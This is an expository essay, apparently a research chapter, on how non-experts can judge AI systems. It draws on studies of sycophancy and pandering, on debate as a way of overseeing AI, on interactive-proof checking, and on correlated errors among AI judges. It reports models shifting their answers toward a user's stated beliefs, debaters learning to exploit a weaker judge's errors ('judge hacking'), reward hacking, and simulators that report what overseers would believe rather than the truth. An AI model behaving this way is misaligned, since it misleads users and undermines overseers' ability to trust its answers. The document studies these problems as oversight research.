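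The study tested six models on 500 items from each of three collections. When the models judged who was at fault in personal quarrels, average scores ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.3) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3). When they chose the better of two written answers, Mistral's average was 1.35 (about 22). The effect generally grew as the user sounded more certain. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero, so it tended to lean away from the user. A negative score is not a sign of independence, because a contrarian source still bases its answer on the questioner's view.

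A chatbot's answer can also shift towards the user's view without changing from yes to no. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this shift. AI judges estimated how probable a claim would seem to someone who had written the user's message, and to someone who had written the model's reply. The test covered 349 claims, with up to 32 user messages per claim expressing different degrees of belief or doubt. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. At a score of 20, the model's expressed opinion moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds.

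Among leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 1 in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. Suppose a model with a score of 28 gives replies that centre on 50%. A user who thinks a claim is 10% likely would get a reply that puts it at about 35%, and a user who thinks it is 90% likely would get one that puts it at about 65%.

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher when the user assigned a task than when the user asked a question. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report that supports discharge. On prompts like this, where the user needed the truth, Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. A chatbot that corrects a mistaken belief in conversation may still write it into a report, so a novice who tests it only with direct questions can overestimate how truthful it is.

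The two conversations should differ only in the stated belief. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 study of one such benchmark, cites findings that reformatting a prompt or reordering its options can change a model's accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions with a stated belief in "yes", a stated belief in "no" and no stated belief. When the user stated the wrong belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's answer and another 18.4% to "uncertain". A test that counts only reversals would therefore miss more than half of the correct answers the model abandoned.

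However, no model's overall share of correct answers fell by more than 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that many other answers became correct even though the user had stated a wrong belief. Models often answer a question differently the second time for no particular reason. Someone running this test should also repeat the question with the same stated belief, to see how often the answer changes anyway.

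Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not work reliably. In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiments, it helped some models and made others worse. Having the model first consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite worked better, bringing most sycophancy scores close to zero.

### When an expert should listen

The test seems unfair to a truthful expert who takes other people's opinions seriously, because on close questions he could fail it by reasoning well. Suppose a noise can come only from the brake pads or a wheel bearing, and the driver guesses right eight times in ten. The driver's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a truthful mechanic is 70% sure it's the pads and hears that the driver suspects the bearing, his odds of 7 to 3 for the pads become 7 to 12, so he should now think the bearing more likely. If he had been 95% sure, he should drop to about 83%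 and still say "pads".

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of what researchers call sycophancy is the useful habit of updating on information in the prompt, taken too far. They gave four leading models questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed such claims from other people as well as from users, and did so more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When a user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers sided more often with the source. It also made little difference whether the answer was meant for the user or only for a private grader, which is hard to explain if the models were agreeing just to please the user.

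Choosing the stated belief at random answers much of the objection. In ordinary conversations, a good expert and a fairly well-informed user will often agree because both tend to be right. But if the driver tosses a coin to decide whether to say "pads" or "bearing", the choice doesn't depend on which part is faulty. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gives no information about the fault. If, over many questions, the source's answers to "I think it's the pads" differ systematically from its answers to "I think it's the bearing", it must be responding to the driver's stated belief.

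The mechanic doesn't know about the coin, though, so he might give the driver's words the weight a sincere opinion deserves. Telling him would prevent this, but it would also ruin the test, because a simulator would then have no apparent belief to follow. The driver can instead check how far the answer moves. If a sincere opinion from the driver should change the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction, the mechanic's odds should differ by a factor of no more than 16 between the two conversations. A larger difference means he gave the driver's opinion more weight than even a sincere one deserves.

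Researchers can also choose questions on which the user's opinion should count for very little. Botas and colleagues used claims about the wider world on which users were unlikely to have evidence that the model lacked, and discarded messages that offered any. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead compared the effect of a belief stated by the user with that of the same belief from an unnamed third person. If neither person is better informed, evidence cannot explain any extra movement towards the user. They found extra movement across several models and tasks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise found that unsupported claims had more influence when they came from the user than from a neutral third party.

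A source can also pass the test by never changing its answer. A mechanic who blames the pads for every noise, for example, would get a perfect score. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad included questions that the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed apparently reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and the source was right in half of these cases. The novice therefore also needs to pass on a good reason to reconsider, such as another garage's measurement of the pads, and see whether the answer changes.

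### Beliefs the user never states

A belief-reading simulator could ignore the user's stated beliefs and follow other signs of what the user thinks. Von Osten could not fool Hans by asking whether two times two was five, because von Osten still had four in mind. Hans watched the questioner's head, whereas a chatbot may have earlier conversations or a profile to go on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their skill at inferring a user's unstated leanings. If a novice states opposite beliefs in two conversations, a chatbot that remembers both, or knows the novice's politics, may still follow the same belief in each.

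Fresh conversations with no profile or memory can remove many of these clues, but they make no difference to a belief-predicting simulator. A mechanic of this sort blames the pads whenever the visible evidence points to them, whichever part the driver claims to suspect. A truthful mechanic who finds worn pads also blames them, but if the bearing is the real fault, only the truthful mechanic will say so. Both mechanics give the same answer whatever the driver claims to suspect, so consistency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish them.

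Claude Fable 5's score of about 1 in conversation is therefore strong evidence against it following users' stated beliefs there, but not against it predicting what people would conclude. The SmartVault's owner would have the same problem. If a screen hid the theft, the human simulator would say the diamond was safe whichever belief the owner stated, because the video would be the same either way.

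## Debates before a less knowledgeable judge

The SmartVault's owner cannot expose a human simulator by questioning it again, but might learn more from a second system rewarded for proving the first one wrong. In a debate, two sources argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single source argues for one answer unopposed.

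### Judging the argument or the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two kinds of reason an argument can give a listener to believe its conclusion. In one, direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. Suppose a mechanic pushes a car's wheel, feels it rock, and concludes that the wheel bearing has worn out. The driver can check that the wheel rocks. But if a second mechanic replies that a worn steering joint would also make it rock, the driver can't tell from the rocking which part has worn out. Many of an expert's premises are too esoteric for a novice to check, and even when the novice can check one, it is hard to judge how strongly it supports the conclusion.

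In indirect argumentative justification, the listener judges the arguers rather than their arguments. Suppose two mechanics disagree in front of a driver. The first answers every point the second makes, while the second never answers the first. The driver can't tell whether the answers are correct, but can notice which points went unanswered. Goldman calls the first mechanic's advantage dialectical superiority. The best explanation for it may be that the first mechanic knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right.

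Goldman gives quick, smooth replies much less weight than unanswered objections as evidence of who is the better expert, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

Even when this inference works, it shows only which expert knows more. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* separates that question from whether an expert sincerely says what he believes. An expert who models the novice's beliefs could also know the subject well enough to answer every objection.

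### Prepared advocates

Guerrero also doubts that dialectical superiority shows who knows more. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even when the expert has nothing to say about its content. Since the listener can't judge the content, an empty reply counts as much as a real one. Lawyers prepare witnesses this way, and companies do the same with their salespeople. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. This supports his broader argument that novices need expertise of their own to use Goldman's tests.

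The significance of an unanswered objection therefore depends on who the rival might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine expert answers every objection in 60% of debates, an ignorant amateur in 10% and a coached advocate in 90%. Answering every objection then favours the expert over the amateur by 6 to 1, but it favours the coached advocate over the expert by 3 to 2.

AI systems are now better advocates than the best human debaters, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a position on UK policy, had them chat with a persuader, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research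 and could win cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

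The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a participant could have checked very few of the AI's claims unaided. The policy questions also had no agreed right answers, and the AI argued for positions the debaters had chosen in advance. The experiment therefore measured persuasion separately from truth. In a debate about a factual question, the two are mixed, because a judge may side with the truth or merely with the better persuader. The usual precaution is to have two copies of the same AI system debate each other, in the hope that their skills cancel out and leave only any advantage the truth provides.

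### What a rival has to gain

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate. Their proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Suppose a driver is sure that the brake pads are causing a noise, but the real fault is the wheel bearing. A simulator agrees that it is the pads. If a second mechanic has to argue for the bearing, his best move is to find evidence that doesn't fit the driver's belief. He might point out that the noise gets louder in left-hand bends, even when nobody is braking, which the driver can test by going round a few. The second mechanic wins by correcting the false belief that the simulator depends on.

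This could work even against a belief-predicting simulator, because the debate adds to the evidence the driver can see. In the earlier notation, *b*(*q*) becomes what the driver would believe after hearing both sides. If the debate makes *b*(*q*) match the true answer *t*(*q*), a simulator that predicts the driver's final belief has to give the true answer, so the driver can rely on it without knowing which mechanic is the simulator.

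The rival may have no evidence to show the judge. If a thief has put a perfect screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, a second system can tell the owner about the screen, but the video will look the same as before.

Both sides may also appeal to what the judge already believes. If debaters can choose their answers and are rewarded for winning, both may choose the pads. Assigning them opposite answers guarantees that one defends the bearing, but not that he gives good reasons. He might notice that the driver dislikes the last garage and say that it must have fitted a cheap bearing. His opponent might flatter the driver's ear for brake noises. The verdict would then depend on which answer better fitted the driver's other opinions.

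### Debates over hidden texts

Many early experiments used questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters in 2024, and their judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

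The judge could weigh the evidence that the debaters presented from the passage, but could not look for evidence that both had left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters had been helping partly by finding evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

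Consultancy was also a weak baseline to compare with debate. In many of these experiments, the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. An AI system in ordinary use chooses its own answer and is usually right more often than that.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic situation. They gave people hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it, which helped them when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who searched online to check the model's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

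### Judges whose beliefs were known

To test whether debate can correct a false belief, an experimenter has to know what the judge believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues recorded this for 507 human judgements. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They linked each pair to a general belief, which was either true or false. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will be inclined to believe that the United States merely funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights.

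About half the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one. Most of them chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
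|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Voted in a group after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Voted, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and the two voting rows are too large to attribute to chance. Carro and colleagues report that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, while consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

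This is modest support for debate. The judges who read a debate and answered the same question started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those who questioned a consultant. They also ended only 7.6 points above guessing. If a judge is equally good at recognising either answer, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. More confident verdicts were more accurate. When people rated their confidence after a debate at 85 out of 100 or higher, 75% of their judgements were right, which gives a ratio of 3, but only 28% of the judgements were that confident.

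A judge could check from the transcript whether each debater's points were consistent and whether the other had answered them, and could also compare the points with common knowledge. Anyone who remembered Concorde had good reason to doubt the debater who denied that supersonic aircraft existed, but common knowledge didn't help with a claim about mirror-image molecules. For most questions, the judges therefore had to rely on something close to Goldman's indirect justification.

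Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct some false beliefs when neither debater is targeting them, but not what would happen if a debater had modelled the judge.

### Weaker AI judges and panels

If AI systems learn from debates on a large scale, other AI systems will probably do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several weaker models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models' scores did not change significantly. The larger models' training data probably contained many of the facts, which left little for debate to add.

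The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the model started from a false belief, and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the model started from a true one. These changes are small, but they are what one would expect if the judge read two opposing cases and accepted whichever fit its existing view. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% among judges with a false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% among those with a true one, as if the judge moved toward whatever the consultant argued.

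Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate. The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to abandon it for strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

Asking more judges helped people more than it helped AI systems. Human groups did best when their members voted separately. Discussion after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. When individual people discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

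No form of voting significantly improved the accuracy of panels of AI judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. When they could disagree, outvoted judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, perhaps because the judges were less likely to share mistakes.

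### Debaters who learn the judge's mistakes

A debater that trains before the same judge thousands of times can learn what persuades that judge without anyone telling it. When a debater exploits a judge's errors, researchers call it judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

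A judge who is accurate on average can still be easy to exploit. Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, and the judge is right about nine of them. If the disputed claim is chosen at random, the judge reaches the right result 90% of the time, but a dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to the one the judge gets wrong will win every time.

The judge can do little about this alone. They can check individual steps, but a claim they are systematically wrong about will seem to pass. An honest opponent might expose the mistake, but only by convincing the judge on the point where the judge's reasoning fails.

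In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems before a weaker AI judge. The debaters' answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, which is called judge hacking. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate did less reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) than models trained in the standard way on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking while still allowing judge hacking.

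### A critic the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge more information. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, assessed whether the answer was right and gave reasons. The judge, a weaker model, received the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer, so neither had to defend a position it judged false.

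The judge could check a good deal without help. If the critic gave an input on which the program would fail, the judge could work through the code with that input. In the puzzles, which require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, the judge could try the proposed rule on the examples. These checks provide direct justification, because the judge does not need to decide whether to trust the critic.

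Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. They scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, mainly because it made the judge better at recognising wrong answers. In the other two pairs, it made no significant difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. One of these judges had done its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts from consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those from debates. In debates, it treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it. Five pairs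 are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. Goldman's novice learns about the experts by watching them answer each other, but a judge who can test the first objection has less need to see the later exchanges.

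### How many checks are enough

A judge who can check something still has to decide when to stop. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work this out for a person questioning a single model. They borrow from interactive proofs, an area of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying.

In their example, a model produces a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser breaks this claim into requirements, for example that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel, and checks a random selection of them against the original records. Anyone can compare two times unaided, and the model cannot steer the organiser towards the requirements that the schedule meets.

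Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the organiser does carry it out correctly. Even if every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most *p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The procedure is then:

1. Start with a score of 1, and choose a tolerable risk *δ* of accepting a false claim.
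2. After each check that the claim passes, divide the score by *p*. If the claim fails a check, reject it.
3. Accept the claim if the score reaches 1/*δ*. If time runs out first, reject it.

If the claim is false, the score is divided by *p* with a probability of at most *p* and otherwise drops to 0, so on average it does not rise. A score that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and does not rise on average has a probability of at most *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ*. This holds whatever the model says and however well it understands the organiser, so for claims of this kind the organiser does not need to know whether the model is a truthful expert or a simulator.

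The method can require a lot of work. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the schedule breaks only one, the organiser checks correctly 95% of the time, and the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim is 5%. A false claim passes each random check with probability up to 0.9525, so the organiser needs 62 successful checks, about three times the work of going through the whole list once. Fewer checks are needed when each one is likely to expose an error. One standard test for multiplying large tables of numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. With the same 95% reliability, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.525, and five successful checks are enough.

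More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If the model answers adequately 98% of the time, a true claim has at least a 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, chance of passing each check. This guarantees about a 70% chance of acceptance over five checks, but only about 1% over 62.

Zhang and colleagues proved these results but did not test them on people, so nobody yet knows how reliably a tired organiser would do the checking. The method also needs records that the model cannot alter and a list that covers everything that could go wrong. The SmartVault's owner has neither, because a thief may have tampered with the camera and the owner cannot list tricks that no human has thought of.

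### Letting the experts settle it

A judge who can check almost nothing might ask the experts to resolve their disagreement instead of arguing about it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 very hard multiple-choice questions. Two strong models had given different answers to each question, and exactly one of the answers was right. In each round, the models identified the main point they disagreed on, reconsidered it, and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. A weak model then gave the final answer.

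The weak judges were right about 20% of the time when they answered alone. They were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading the two models' separate arguments, and 62.1% after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement. The debate result is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two answers at random. The advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

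The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The two models agreed on an answer for at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how often the models agree on the correct answer. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions on average, so a judge who knew which model was better could have scored slightly higher by always believing it.

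The questions were at graduate level or harder, so the judge could check little without help except that the two models agreed in the end. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and accept that their method and debate are similarly vulnerable if the models are not. They also kept only questions on which the models had first disagreed. Two models that simulated the same judge's beliefs well would agree on what the judge already believed before any discussion.

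## A guru and his followers: when agreement is evidence

A driver will usually feel surer that the brake pads are the problem if five garages say so than if only one does. Counting the people who agree seems a natural way to use such agreement. Lehrer and Wagner's 1981 model gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so each extra person who agrees pulls the listener further towards the shared view.

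Goldman objects with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes because he believes it. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they are right whenever he is. But a novice who polls a thousand of them gets no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone would provide. Likewise, if four people repeat a rumour that they all accepted uncritically from one source, the fourth telling adds no evidence to the first.

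### One believer and two

Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios, which he calls likelihood quotients. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "the pads are worn", and let X(H) mean that a person X believes it. Learning that X believes H should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H).

If a second person, Y, believes H too, the rules of probability give a quotient for the two beliefs together. It is the quotient for X multiplied by an extra factor:

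P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

The top of this fraction is the chance that Y agrees with X when X is right, and the bottom is the chance that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, Y always agrees, so both chances are 1. The fraction is then 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right.

Even if Y is not a blind follower and agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, Y's agreement adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false, which Goldman calls partial conditional independence. Under full conditional independence, X's and Y's beliefs are linked only through the truth of the matter, and Y's agreement adds as much weight as Y's belief would have carried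 alone.

Agreement among five people on a yes/no question can provide very different amounts of evidence. In this example, the novice starts with even odds and the guru is right 80% of the time. Each critical follower checks the guru's opinions separately and endorses 95% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones.

| Who agrees | Calculation | Odds that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent people, each right 80% of the time | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 1,024 to 1 |
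| The guru and four critical followers | 4 × (0.95/0.60)⁴ | about 25 to 1 |
| The guru and four blind followers | 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 1 |

Goldman describes two ways Y could come to discriminate. Y might investigate independently of X, like a second mechanic who takes off the wheel and measures the pads without hearing the first diagnosis. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

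A small group can outweigh a large one. If three independent people who are each right 80% of the time agree, their agreement favors their claim by 64 to 1. If an equally reliable guru and a hundred blind followers disagree with them, the evidence still favors the three by 16 to 1. In Goldman's example, creationists outnumber evolutionary scientists. Goldman would still not tell a novice to side with the creationists, assuming that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do.

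The novice has to know something about how the experts reached their opinions, and Levy doubts that novices can judge this. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence about whether the experts formed their opinions independently may assume they did and count how many hold each view. Goldman replies that this is a poor default because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group.

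### The choice of a guru

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add no evidence, arguing that its proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence. For example, someone who blindly repeats a mechanic's diagnoses may have chosen that mechanic very carefully.

A guru's followers can be evidence that he is right when the novice does not know how good he is. Suppose a town has two gurus, one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right half the time. If a novice hears one of them without knowing which, the odds that he is right are about 1.9 to 1. Now suppose each follower has a three-in-four chance of picking the better guru. If the guru the novice hears has one follower, the odds rise to about 2.6 to 1. If four people chose separately and all chose him, the odds are about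 3.9 to 1.

Coady is therefore right that even blind followers can add some evidence. But however many followers this guru has, his opinion can never be worth more than 4 to 1, because they can help a novice find the better guru but cannot correct the guru's mistakes. Goldman's conclusion holds for the case in the table, where the novice already knew that the guru was right 80% of the time and so learned nothing from the followers' choice.

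The followers must also have chosen the guru on some basis connected with the truth. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy others' choices instead of using their own information. After the first few choices, additional followers add no evidence. Something similar happened among Huang's simulated agents when early luck attracted followers. Coady defends going by the numbers only with qualifications.

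A simulator's popularity may be even less informative. People who cannot check its answers may choose it because it agrees with them, and in Naveed and Fain's experiment they trusted the ordinary chatbot more than the one that was more accurate. If followers tend to choose the worse source, a large following is evidence against a source.

### Five simulators of one novice

Goldman's proof applies to simulators if we put the novice in the guru's place. Suppose a driver believes that the brake pads are worn, and five belief-reading mechanics each have a 99% chance of repeating the driver's belief, whether or not it is true. Each mechanic is then a non-discriminating reflector of the driver. A driver who was 80% sure before visiting the five garages should still be 80% sure afterwards.

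If five mechanics each predict what the driver would believe, their answers all come from the evidence the driver can see, just as the followers' opinions all come from the guru. The first mechanic's answer may be useful, since it can tell the driver what a careful look at the car would have suggested. The other four answers add nothing to the first, and if the driver has already looked carefully, none of the five adds anything.

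Agreement also can't show that the five are truthful. If truthful mechanics answer a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, all five will agree about 77% of the time. Five belief-reading simulators will agree about 95% of the time. Unanimity is therefore slight evidence that the five are simulators, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.81 for truthful mechanics over simulators.

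### How often AI models make the same mistake

People already use agreement between AI systems as a check. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to plan and carry out programming tasks. The developers trusted an agent's work more when a second agent agreed with it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews are evidence that some experienced users reason this way, but weaker evidence of how many do.

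The more often the second agent makes the same mistakes as the first, the less its agreement should add. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 that they always failed together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

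If two such judges are each right 92% of the time, whichever response is better, one judge's verdict favors the response it picks by 11.5 to 1. Agreement between the two would favor that response by about 132 to 1 if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.56 it favors it by only about 19 to 1.

Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel with shared errors. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Their main panel used five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The ten judges therefore carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models about as much as 1.4. The number measures how much information the panel loses and does not predict how accurate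 its majority vote will be. Adding the five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised the number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models from different companies still had the most accurate vote.

Older and much larger comparisons found the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

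Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Such a judge has the same weakness as the impatient novice who marks an expert's answers by personal opinion.

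When models share mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found shared errors in forecasting too, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared mistakes may also explain why panels of AI judges gained little from voting on debates.

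Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities, and repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average. Averaging many answers removes this variation but doesn't correct any error in the model's average. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

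None of this shows that the models were simulating anyone. The study of estimates notes that similar training text, peculiarities of the questions or errors in the answer key could all produce shared mistakes, though an audit suggested that the answer key was not the main source. Still, people wrote most of the training text, so a mistake the models share may well be one the novice shares. For example, five models may all say that Adam and Eve ate an apple because that is a popular belief, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit.

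Models can also agree because they copy one another, and hiding their answers from each other helps tell this cause from the other. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) did this with a well-known logic puzzle. Agreement collapsed among models in ordinary chat mode, so they had acted much like followers. Models that reasoned at length before answering still mostly agreed, probably because they all recognised the puzzle. On a disguised version, groups of these models again agreed almost completely, and most of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Keeping sources apart therefore stops them from following each other but does not make them independent.

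### Where wrong answers scatter

Agreement is much better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, because two models that make unrelated mistakes in a calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and used a panel of four models from different developers, each working alone, to choose among them. The first model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing by the panel's most common answer gave a correct solution 56.7% of the time, which was every problem for which the 12 solutions included one.

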